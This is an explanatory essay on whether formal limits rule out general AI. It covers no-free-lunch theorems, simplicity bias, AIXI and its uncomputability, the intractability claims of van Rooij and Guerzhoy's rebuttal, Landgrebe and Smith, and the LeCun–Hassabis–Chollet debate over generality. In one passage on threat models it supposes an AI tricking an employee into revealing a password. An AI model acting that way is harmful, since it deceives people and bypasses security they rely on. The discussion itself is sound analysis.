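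GPT-3 could have picked up this tendency from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained copies of GPT-2 with random settings. They had the copies generate sequences of ten 0s and 1s, and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the block that repeats. A row of 0s has complexity 1, and the alternating sequence 0101010101 has complexity 2. The copies produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones. The researchers also drew 100,000 sequences of length 100 from the untrained model, from the trained model and from a uniform distribution. Both models produced simpler sequences on average than the uniform distribution did. These tests show that the networks start with a bias toward simplicity, but repetition is a crude kind of simplicity, and the tests don't show that the bias covers the patterns that matter in science or business.

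Goldblum and colleagues use a calculation to dispute a popular reading of the theorems, that a human expert must pick a specialized method for each new problem. If a program tests 100 million candidate models on 20,000 held-out examples and picks the best, there is a more than 99% probability that that model's error on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test result. 20,000 examples are enough because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The guarantee assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, and it doesn't ensure that any of the candidates is good.

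Later research has offered explanations for the simplicity bias, several of which Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland review in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026). Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that when a wide network with random settings happens to fit the data, it is disproportionately likely to compute something a much narrower network could also compute. Arthur Jacot showed that, under certain assumptions, a measure of the size of a network's settings is linked to the size of the smallest circuit that does the same job. Nobody yet knows whether ordinary training keeps that measure small, or whether the bias extends to everything a short program can do.

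### Good predictions without the right mechanism

A system can use the structure in its data without finding the structure its users hoped for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths from geometry, but Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained those paths and applied to new problems. The researchers asked whether a neural network would be more like Kepler's geometry or Newton's law.

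They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million adjustable parameters and learned to predict where each planet would be next. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation a prediction accounts for, and 1 is a perfect score.)

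Vafa and colleagues then applied what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests how a trained network generalizes from the examples in many small new tasks. In Newton's physics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next, so a network that had learned this should treat two situations alike when those quantities are alike. The researchers made 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of these quantities, and trained a copy of the network further on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different physical situations and different answers for similar ones.

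In a more direct test, the researchers trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, using examples of the correct force. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the network's answers. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, all of them nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same program found Newton's law every time when they used it on a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

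Tests on the board game Othello gave similar results. Transformers trained on 20 million games nearly always chose legal moves. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether a trained transformer treated two sequences of moves alike when they led to the same board, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.70, and a transformer without that training scored 0.71. The trained transformer was worse at distinguishing sequences that led to different boards, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. Further tests suggested that transformers trained on the game tended to group boards by which moves were legal next, which is all the original task required.

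*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with orbits to particular design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so their network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little noise during training, which stopped small errors from building up. They then varied how much of the past the network received as input.

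| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

These figures measure how accurately a simple formula could recover each quantity from the network's internal activity. With two positions, the network computed a force very close to Newton's. With a hundred, it fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, and its long-range predictions were better. Training for accurate prediction therefore did not favor the deeper law.

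This reply weakens the view that transformers can't represent physical laws. It doesn't show that the improved network would pass the original probe, because Liu and colleagues looked for a quantity inside the network, while the original probe tested how a network handles a new task. They also used a simpler set of orbits. Their bias, a window of two positions, is much more general than the law of gravity, but they chose it because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two. Both studies used small networks trained on a narrow range of simulated data, so neither settles what a large model with access to textbooks and experiments can do.

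### Simple compared with what?

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that real data and neural networks share a bias toward simplicity, but they ask "low complexity relative to what, and why?" Simplicity depends on the language of description, and with a suitable language, any preference can count as a preference for short descriptions. Evidence from past datasets can't ultimately justify a bias, because choosing one that worked on earlier problems is itself a kind of learning, and they prove that a no-free-lunch theorem applies to it too. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, the problems already solved give no information about the next one.

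They make the point with a toy version of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population has a fixed rule that turns any of 19 inputs into one of 19 outputs. Each day, all the creatures receive the same input, and only those whose output equals it survive. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. But if the population started with every possible rule in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will survive a new input on the fourth day, the same proportion as on the first, so selection has produced no general skill. Real evolution could do better because chemistry produces simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones, which biased the starting population.

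Ebtekar and colleagues' solution is to favor whatever a short program can produce when it may consult everything the learner already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can retrieve it with one short command, and someone who has memorized the play needs only the title. They apply this measure of program length to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that combines the predictions of all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. They prove that, apart from a small constant, a rival can beat this method by no more than the amount of extra information about the data that the rival's own code contains. To win by a lot, a rival must have some of the answers built in.

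This changes what the no-free-lunch theorems mean for a learner in practice. In the textbook version, the predictor that succeeds where the learner fails may have the correct labels built in. Nobody could pick that predictor without already knowing the labels, so it isn't a useful competitor.

The proof shows that no available alternative would predict much better than the ideal method. It doesn't guarantee that the ideal method will predict well, so it doesn't refute Hume. It also doesn't establish that existing AI systems come close to the ideal, and Ebtekar and colleagues call the evidence for that preliminary.

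### How far does the structure reach?

Equal weighting is very easy to refute. If a 200-bit rule predicts a million yes-or-no labels with 55% accuracy, the labels can be described with about 7,000 fewer bits. By the counting bound, the chance of this under equal weighting is less than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰, yet the rule is wrong 45% of the time. Compression can therefore prove that a field has some structure even when almost everything in it remains unpredictable.

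Low complexity doesn't make a problem easy either. A short program and a short key can produce an encrypted message of any length, so the message has low Kolmogorov complexity. But it still looks like random noise to someone without the key. A learner needs patterns that it can find with the time and data it has.

The experiments also cover only some of the relevant domains. Goldblum and colleagues studied photographs, tables and number sequences, and the work on orbits used simulated physics, while the threat models concern research, software, persuasion and strategy. The case is strong that research and software have exploitable structure, since people in those fields already work by finding regularities and using them. How far a learner could improve on people at persuasion and strategy is less certain, because opponents change their behavior once they notice that someone is predicting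 it. A system that had learned only surface patterns, like the orbit network with its five laws of gravity, could fail when the situation became unfamiliar.

Anyone using formal limits to argue against the warnings would therefore have to show that the structure in these fields is too weak, too hard to find or too different from one field to the next for a single system to master. That is a claim about the world, and the no-free-lunch theorems provide no evidence for it.

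## Is a fully general learner uncomputable, or human-level learning intractable?

The no-free-lunch theorems leave open whether one learner could do well on every problem that has enough structure. Critics of general AI can also appeal to limits on computation. A problem is uncomputable if no program can solve every case of it, however long the program runs. It is intractable if some program can solve every case, but the time it needs grows so fast that it can't solve large cases in practice. Critics can raise uncomputability against perfectly general agents and intractability against the more modest aim of building a machine that learns to behave like a person.

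### A perfectly general agent

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published the measure of intelligence on which, as Hoel noted, Einstein would score rather low. It gives an agent π this score:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

Here μ is an environment, which responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward. The sum covers every environment that a program can simulate. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit shortest program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit shortest program gets a weight of about 1/1,000,000. Perfect performance in the simpler environment therefore adds as much to the score as perfect performance in 1,024 of the more complex ones.

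Because the weights are unequal, agents don't all get the same score, and there is a highest possible score. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI achieves it by definition. AIXI builds on Solomonoff induction, which predicts the next piece of data by combining the predictions of all programs. It gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L) and drops any program that has made a wrong prediction. Suppose the data so far are 1, 1, 1 and only two programs remain. One has 5 bits and prints 1s forever, and the other has 9 bits and prints three 1s followed by 0s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, so the method gives a probability of 16/17, or about 94%, that the next digit is 1.

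If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, someone who always follows the majority in this vote will make at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the data go on forever. That program has a weight of 2^(−1000) and is never wrong, so it always keeps its vote. In a suitable programming language, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1. Each time the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight disappears. After 1,001 mistakes, less weight would remain than the correct program has on its own, which is impossible.

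AIXI applies the same weights to programs that could be simulating its environment. It drops the programs that conflict with what it has seen, calculates the average reward of every possible plan across the remaining programs, and takes the first action of the best plan. Then it repeats this with the new observation. AIXI is a general agent in a precise sense, but no computer can run it.

### Why no computer can run it

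To count the votes, a computer would have to determine which programs will reproduce the data. Some programs run for a long time without printing anything, and they might still print the right digit or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can settle such questions in every case. Suppose a program H could always determine whether another program will eventually stop. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of whatever H predicts. H would be wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

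A computer can approximate the vote by running more and more programs for longer and longer. The estimate keeps improving, but nobody can tell in general how close it is. Hutter also described a version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. A computer could run this version, but each extra bit of program length doubles the work, and there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits.

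In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar uses Turing's result to argue against defining AGI as a system that can solve any problem. No such system can exist if the problems include Turing's, and if they include only solvable ones, the definition depends entirely on which problems are chosen. This is a good reason to avoid the definition, but people can't solve every case of Turing's problem either, and they still master a wide range of subjects.

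The uncomputability argument also implies that real predictors need longer programs to be more general. A program for Putnam's contrary sequence needs only a copy of the predictor it defeats and a few extra lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that eventually masters every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of roughly n bits or more. But the argument doesn't limit how large n can be. Only finitely many programs have at most n bits, so a predictor with a list of the relevant ones built in would succeed, though perhaps nobody knows how to write that list.

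### The choice of programming language

For prediction, the choice of programming language matters little. If a 500-bit program translates one language into another, switching languages raises the limit on mistakes by at most about 500. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the choice can matter enormously for an agent, because an agent's actions determine what evidence it gets.

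Their examples include a language that needs very few bits to describe a world where any departure from a fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. An AIXI agent that uses this language starts out nearly certain that it lives in such a world. As long as the routine brings some reward, the agent never departs from it and so never discovers that the penalty doesn't exist. The routine could be as useless as repeating one action. A predictor with an equally odd language would soon correct itself, because it would receive new data whatever it predicted.

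Leike and Hutter also showed that the intelligence score depends on the language to the same degree. Any computable behavior scores close to the maximum in some language, and an AIXI built for one language can score close to the minimum in another. This supports critics such as Chollet who reject the idea of general intelligence in the abstract. It doesn't show that a real system will get stuck, because Leike and Hutter chose the language to make AIXI fail, while a trained system's starting assumptions come largely from data about the actual world.

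### The danger of trying everything

An agent could avoid the trap by continuing to experiment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021), by Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter, studies agents of this kind. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its performance approaches the best possible in the long run. The paper proves that an agent sure to achieve this in every computable environment will almost certainly end up destroyed or incapacitated, which roughly means that it loses the power to affect what happens. The proof assumes that the real environment never offers the agent nearly the maximum possible reward, so the agent always has something better to look for.

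The reason is that an action that looks disastrous would, in some computable environment, lead to a great reward. An agent that must do well in all of them has to keep testing such actions, and in the real environment some may be fatal. Suppose an agent presses an unlabeled button on day t with probability 1/t, starting on day 2. The probability that it hasn't pressed the button by the end of day N is

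(1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × … × ((N − 1)/N) = 1/N

Suppose an agent explores by pressing a button with probability 1/t on day t, starting on day 2. By day 1,000 the daily chance is only one in a thousand, but the agent is still certain to press the button eventually. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the agent has a 50% chance of never pressing it. But then, if the button is harmless and opens a treasury, the agent may never find out.

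This problem comes from requiring success in every possible world, and a bounded system can avoid it by dropping that requirement. People learn which mushrooms are poisonous by asking someone or reading a book, rather than by eating them all, and they accept that they might miss a delicious one. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent that explores by deferring to a mentor and aims only to do about as well as the mentor. A system trained on human records also learns about many fatal mistakes without making them. The theorem would be more relevant to an agent that had to discover everything by its own trial and error, but such an agent might well destroy itself before it became dangerous to anyone else.

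### Generality on a budget

Majumdar's own definition of AGI applies to systems with limited resources. Besides the agent, it includes a set of tasks, a task distribution, a way of scoring performance, and a budget for resources such as computing power, memory and time. The agent must meet nine requirements, including adaptability, transfer and good use of tools. The most basic requirement is breadth, which means that on a task drawn at random from the distribution, the agent must score at least θ with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate the definition tolerates.

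Majumdar proves that whether an agent is general depends on the task distribution. An agent that is better at one task than another can count as general under a distribution that contains only the first task, but not under one that contains only the second. The same is true of people. A family doctor may be competent with nearly all the patients who come to the clinic, but not in a hospital where every patient needs brain surgery.

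Another theorem concerns changes in the distribution of tasks. Suppose the agent fails on at least one task, and that task comes to make up a share η of its work. If the old failure rate was f, the new one is (1 − η)f + η. With a tolerated failure rate of 5% and an actual rate of 4.9%, the agent stops counting as general once the bad task makes up slightly more than 0.1% of its work. With an actual rate of 1%, this takes slightly more than 4%. The proof requires a shift larger than the tolerated failure rate, although Majumdar describes the shift as arbitrarily small. An agent with a comfortable margin can therefore remain general after small changes. A related theorem states that an agent isn't robust if some permitted change to the tasks has any probability of hurting its performance. The proof works only if the definition tolerates no failures.

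Majumdar presents a further theorem as a limit on transfer. For an agent that has practiced on n tasks, it limits the expected gap between average performance on those tasks and on new ones from the same distribution:

gap ≤ √(2I/n)

I measures how much information about the particular practice tasks the agent has retained. If I is 50 and the agent has practiced on 10,000 tasks, the gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Practice scores are therefore a good guide to scores on new tasks when the agent has seen many tasks and hasn't memorized their details. The bound doesn't limit how well the agent can do on new tasks.

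Majumdar also argues that no procedure can certify generality in all cases. The proof uses a 1953 theorem by Henry Rice, which extends Turing's result about whether programs stop to every property of what programs do, except those that all programs have or none have. Suppose a checker could always recognize general agents. For any program P, someone could build an agent that runs P and, if P stops, then acts like a known general agent. This agent would be general only if P stops, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

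Rice's theorem assumes that programs may run for any length of time, which fits poorly with a definition that includes a budget. If there are finitely many tasks and each has a strict time limit, a checker could in principle run the agent on all of them, though this might take an absurd amount of computation. Even where the theorem applies, it only rules out a single procedure that is right about every agent. An engineer may still be able to prove something about a particular agent, or test it. For example, if an agent fails at least 1% of the time, its chance of passing 300 randomly chosen tasks in a row is below 5%. Majumdar concludes that self-improvement is ill-posed if it relies on a system certifying its own generality, but a system could rely on tests instead.

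These results are a good reason to ask which tasks are meant whenever someone claims that a system is general, but they offer little reassurance about danger. Majumdar holds that claims about AGI are undefined, not false, until someone specifies the tasks. A threat model specifies them when it lists the capabilities that each step needs. The difficulty of certification could also make a dangerous system harder to recognize.

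### Can a machine learn human behavior from examples?

Most AI developers would be satisfied with much less than AIXI. But van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that nobody can create even human-like AI by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They accept that human thought may be a kind of computation, so a program for it may exist, but they argue that finding one this way is intractable.

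They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The AI-by-Learning problem is to find a program A, small enough for her computer's memory, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

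Here s is a random situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s is the set of behaviors that a person might show in that situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability of choosing a human-like behavior by chance. The required margin over chance, ε(n), can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviors are human-like, chance performance is 1%. With n = 100 and ε(n) = 1/n², the program needs to reach only 1.01%. The method only has to find such a program with reasonable probability.

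According to the Ingenia theorem, this problem is intractable despite the low bar. The proof relies on a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara about a different problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, a player receives examples labeled 0 or 1 and is promised that either some small, fast program gets every label right or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip. The player has to work out which is true.

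Hirahara proved that telling the two possibilities apart is NP-hard, even though they are very different. This means that a fast method for doing so would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as fitting exams into a timetable. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues then reason as follows:

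1. Suppose a fast method could solve AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the labeled examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, as if they were situations and human behaviors.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin flip, a perfect program must exist. If none does, then very probably no good program exists.
5. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible.

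They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which may look human but will go wrong in exponentially many situations. They also argue that building the mind in parts wouldn't help, because a fast way to build and join the parts would also be a fast way to build the whole.

### The missing link to human behavior

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out a flaw in step 2. A method that learns from examples of human behavior needs to work only on human behavior. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a fast program can sample, including sources that resemble nothing people do. If the learning method fails on those examples, we can't infer how well it does on human data.

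The proof does work if AI-by-Learning means learning from every such source. But then it shows only that no fast method can learn every function that a fast program can compute. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s, at least under standard assumptions, and encryption is an example.

To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behavior with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof uses no facts about people, so the rest of it stays the same. It would then show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. It would even show that learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones is intractable.

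The proof might still be repaired if human behavior contained something as hard to learn as a cipher. People can follow instructions to carry out complicated procedures, including encryption. Guerzhoy doubts that this is enough, because people usually need pen and paper for such work, and a learner that could see the intermediate steps would have a much easier task. If the steps and the key are secret, the learner will fail, but so would any person in its place. In many other cases, the procedure may already exist as computer code that a learner could read.

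According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that the theorem only allows data that a fast program can produce. This restriction makes the result more interesting than a no-free-lunch theorem, because it excludes the patternless worlds that dominate Wolpert's average. But fast programs can produce a huge variety of data, and the restriction doesn't connect the hard cases to human behavior.

Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, restate the theorem as an established result. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They don't answer Guerzhoy's objection in their main text, but they add an argument about time. Human thinking can deal with an unlimited range of situations, they argue, and engineers build every AI system in hours, months or years, so no existing system can have human generality. This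 argument relies on the same theorem to show that the available time is too short. Children also learn to behave like people within a couple of decades. They do so with a helpful inductive bias from evolution, and a proof about all possible data leaves out that kind of help.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts doubts about language models by the kind of limit they appeal to, such as uncomputability, intractability or unlearnability. It gives the Ingenia theorem as an example of a purported proof whose flaws a formal statement helps to expose.

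Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human behavior is easy to learn, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Their argument is stronger as a reply to people who say AGI is inevitable. But a substantial chance of catastrophe would be enough to justify warnings about AI. Resembling people also isn't the ability that matters most for those warnings. Chess programs can learn by playing against themselves, without examples of human play, and they beat every human player with moves that people often find strange.

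### Planning is hard in the worst case

An agent also has to plan, and planning is hard even when the agent knows exactly how its world works. Sixty yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of 60 doors is open, allow more than a billion billion situations. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that, for a standard kind of planning problem built from such facts, deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is at least as hard as every NP problem, and probably harder. Some goals also require extremely long plans, however intelligent the agent is. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 64 disks, the shortest solution has 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, which would take about 585 billion years at one move per second.

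Results of this kind describe the hardest cases of a problem. Guerzhoy gives the example of satisfiability, the problem of setting each of a list of variables to true or false so that every condition in a set holds. The general problem is NP-hard, but if each condition involves at most two variables, a simple method solves it quickly. Someone who knows only that satisfiability is NP-hard can't tell whether a particular case is difficult.

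An agent can also settle for a plan that is good enough. Suppose a robot has to rearrange stacks of blocks on a table by moving one block at a time. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but the robot could move every misplaced block, and any block above one, onto the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up. Any plan has to move each of these blocks at least once, and this method moves each at most twice, so its plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one. Exact answers are sometimes feasible too. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of points is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 researchers found a round trip through 85,900 points from a computer chip design and proved that none was shorter.

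Ordinary cases can also be hard. Modern encryption relies on problems that seem to be hard in nearly every case, not just in the worst one. A threat model that requires an AI to break strong encryption by calculation may well fail for this reason, but one in which the AI tricks an employee into revealing a password wouldn't face that obstacle. Planning results can therefore count against a particular step in a threat model, but only if someone shows that the step requires solving a hard case.

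### Can mathematics model a mind?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith raised a different objection in a 2022 book and restated it in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that nobody can obtain a mathematical model of a mind, so programmers have nothing to put into the computer. They don't claim that a mind would take too long to compute.

They see a human being as a complex system, one that keeps changing, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts. Such systems are non-ergodic, which means the average over one long history can differ from the average over many possible histories. They illustrate this with a bet that multiplies a gambler's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The expected amount grows by 5% per round, but one win and one loss together multiply the money by 0.9. If a gambler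 starts with $100, the average over all possible histories after 100 rounds is $13,150, but a gambler who wins half the rounds has about 52 cents.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that past data are an unreliable guide to complex systems. The usual guarantees of machine learning apply only if new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life never meets this condition, so good results in training and testing can't ensure good results later.

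The gambling example also shows that a process can be non-ergodic and still be possible to model. A few lines of arithmetic describe the bet completely, and a learner could estimate both factors from past rounds. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the bet is simple and say that real complex systems lack its regularity. Their case therefore depends on how irregular human life is, which can't be determined from the definition of non-ergodicity. Similarly, a learner loses a guarantee when the distribution changes, but it may still succeed. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained predicted orbits almost perfectly in solar systems it had never seen, though it failed when the task itself changed.

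Landgrebe and Smith respond to two theoretical objections. One appeals to theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They reply that these theorems don't show that training will find the right network, or that human behavior is a fixed function. The other objection is that the brain is a physical system and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith don't think that minds involve anything non-physical. But a simulation would need the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the brain's surroundings, and nobody could measure all that.

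Landgrebe and Smith are right that showing AGI is possible in principle doesn't provide a method for building it. But they assume, less convincingly, that AGI would need a detailed model of human intelligence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport's (2023) review of their book, distinguishes between emulating a system, which means copying how it works in detail, and simulating it, which requires only similar results. Most AI researchers want similar results. Human intelligence also varies from person to person, so a machine would only have to fall somewhere within that range.

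Rapaport also questions the demand for accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars would need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. Scientists don't have a perfect model of the universe either, but their models are good enough to be useful. Landgrebe and Smith also write that complex systems don't fit "any known type of mathematical model", which leaves open the possibility that someone will find a new type. Rapaport concludes that they have shown at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematics. He adds that a textbook they cite on complex systems describes these systems as "algorithmic".

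The 2026 restatement doesn't close this gap. Landgrebe and Smith say they do not think people can create the mathematics needed, with or without learning algorithms, but they offer no proof. They also say the human brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes without preparation, an ability they call intelligence. Yet people have no exact mathematical model of one another or of their societies. If people can act intelligently without one, the lack of such a model doesn't by itself show that a machine could not.

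## Are humans and current AI systems general, or collections of specialised skills?

People are a common counterexample to arguments about what machines can't learn, since they learn medicine, plumbing and chess with the same kind of brain. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks this example is misleading. In a December 2025 podcast, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's sense of their own generality is "simply an illusion". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported these remarks and the reply from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

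### The case for specialization

LeCun's main example is chess, at which he says humans "suck". A strong player has to search a branching tree of moves and replies, and the brain lacks the speed and memory to search far. He repeats the point in an interview, LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), saying that if people had general intelligence, a $30 gadget would not beat them at chess.

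Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, extend this to Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player ever. Computers easily beat him, and a program that can do so is not particularly hard to write. The researchers conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only in comparison with other people. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and seeing, so these tasks feel easy even though computers struggle with them. Chess and arithmetic feel hard, but computers need little computing power to do them. Since people rarely notice the tasks they can't do, they mistake the range of tasks they can do for the full range of possible tasks.

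Goldfeder and colleagues expect a narrow AI system to outdo a broad one partly because of harmful transfer. Transfer is the effect that learning one task has on performance at another, and it can be helpful or harmful.

A toy model shows how learning a second task can hurt or help performance on the first. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, w, and its error is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. Training on A alone sets w to 1, which gives no error on A. Training equally on both tasks sets w to 0, which gives an error of 1 on each, because moving w to reduce the error on one task increases it on the other. If the model instead has a separate adjustable number for each task and can tell which task it faces, it can do both without error. If both tasks needed w = 1, training on both would help, because the model would have more examples from which to estimate the same number.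 The effect of a second task therefore depends on the model's capacity and on what the tasks have in common. The no-free-lunch theorems don't determine either of these for real tasks.

Some large AI models contain many specialized parts and send each piece of input to only a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues see this routing as an acknowledgment that a single set of shared parts can't do everything well. But someone who asks such a model a legal question and then a chemistry question is still using one system. The brain has specialized parts too, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves call it "a system of systems".

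AlphaFold made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures because its designers concentrated on that problem. Goldfeder and colleagues say that one AI should fold our proteins and another should fold our laundry. They expect a system that does both to predict protein structures less well than AlphaFold, unless it specializes internally through routing or separate modules. This exception greatly weakens the argument against general agents, because an agent with a module for each job could still do both.

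### General or universal?

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the tasks it learns. He considered a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called both the brain and the large models behind current AI "approximate Turing Machines", after Turing's idealized computer, which can run any program.

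The ability to compute anything in principle is a poor guide to what a system can do before a deadline. A person with unlimited paper could carry out any program by hand, but if a chess program uses 100 billion operations to choose a move, a person doing one operation per second would need about 3,200 years. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran similarly points out, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that a universal Turing machine can imitate any other, but usually much more slowly, so it might count as much less intelligent.

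Goldfeder and colleagues answer Hassabis in a similar way. They write that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". A count supports this. A hundred yes-or-no features can describe 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰, and there are 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label all of those cases yes or no. A memory of 10²⁰ bits, far larger than any computer's, can distinguish at most 2 to the power of 10²⁰ labelings, which is less than 1 in 2 to the power of 10³⁰ of the total.

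But this is true of every machine anyone could build. By this standard, a chess computer, a person and an AI that outthinks every person all cover almost nothing, so the standard can't help tell which of them is dangerous.

Hassabis also drew the opposite conclusion from the chess example. He found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. This is a better reply than the one about Turing machines. Humans designed the $30 gadget that beats them at chess. Being able to build or get a tool for a task can make up for being bad at it, as in Byrnes's example of an AI that can't predict how a protein folds but knows how to get AlphaFold. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that people adapt well only to the kinds of task they evolved for. To account for aircraft, they would have to define those kinds so broadly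 that the definition would also cover much of the science and engineering in the threat models.

### Chollet's middle position

François Chollet used the no-free-lunch theorem in 2017 to deny that general intelligence exists. He is more careful in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he grants that the theorem's equal weighting of all possible tasks doesn't match the tasks that matter in our universe. He takes the theorem's main lesson to be that a learner needs assumptions, and he sees people's innate assumptions about objects, other agents, small numbers and space as the source of their ability to learn.

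Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to swim and climb better than average, so it makes sense to call someone fit in general. Human bodies evolved on the African savanna and can also climb Everest and swim the English Channel, but they would die almost anywhere else in the universe. Chollet thinks the mind can likewise solve a far wider range of problems than those that shaped it, but is still specialized compared with the range of all conceivable problems.

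His examples show how sharply human ability can drop when a task changes slightly. People quickly find a nearly shortest round trip through a small number of points on a page. When asked for the longest trip instead, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules. They are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three and practically helpless in four.

For Chollet, generality is a matter of degree, and it depends on which tasks are in scope. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, a system that reaches a given level of skill on a task gets this score:

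difficulty / (priors + experience)

Difficulty measures how far the solution goes beyond what the training situations reveal. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. The full measure averages over the tasks in scope and gives more weight to skills that people value more. If two systems reach the same skill but one needed four times as much prior knowledge and experience, that system gets a quarter of the other's score.

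This definition explains why Chollet isn't impressed by skill alone. Developers can increase a system's skill by giving it built-in knowledge or more training data. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, practiced for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

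Chollet sees no reason to assume that people learn as efficiently as possible, and says that engineers may build systems with a broader scope than humans have. Goldfeder and colleagues think that calling human intelligence "general" in a limited sense is a contradiction in terms. Their disagreement with Chollet is mostly about the word, since both sides accept that people are adaptable within limits and that machines could exceed them.

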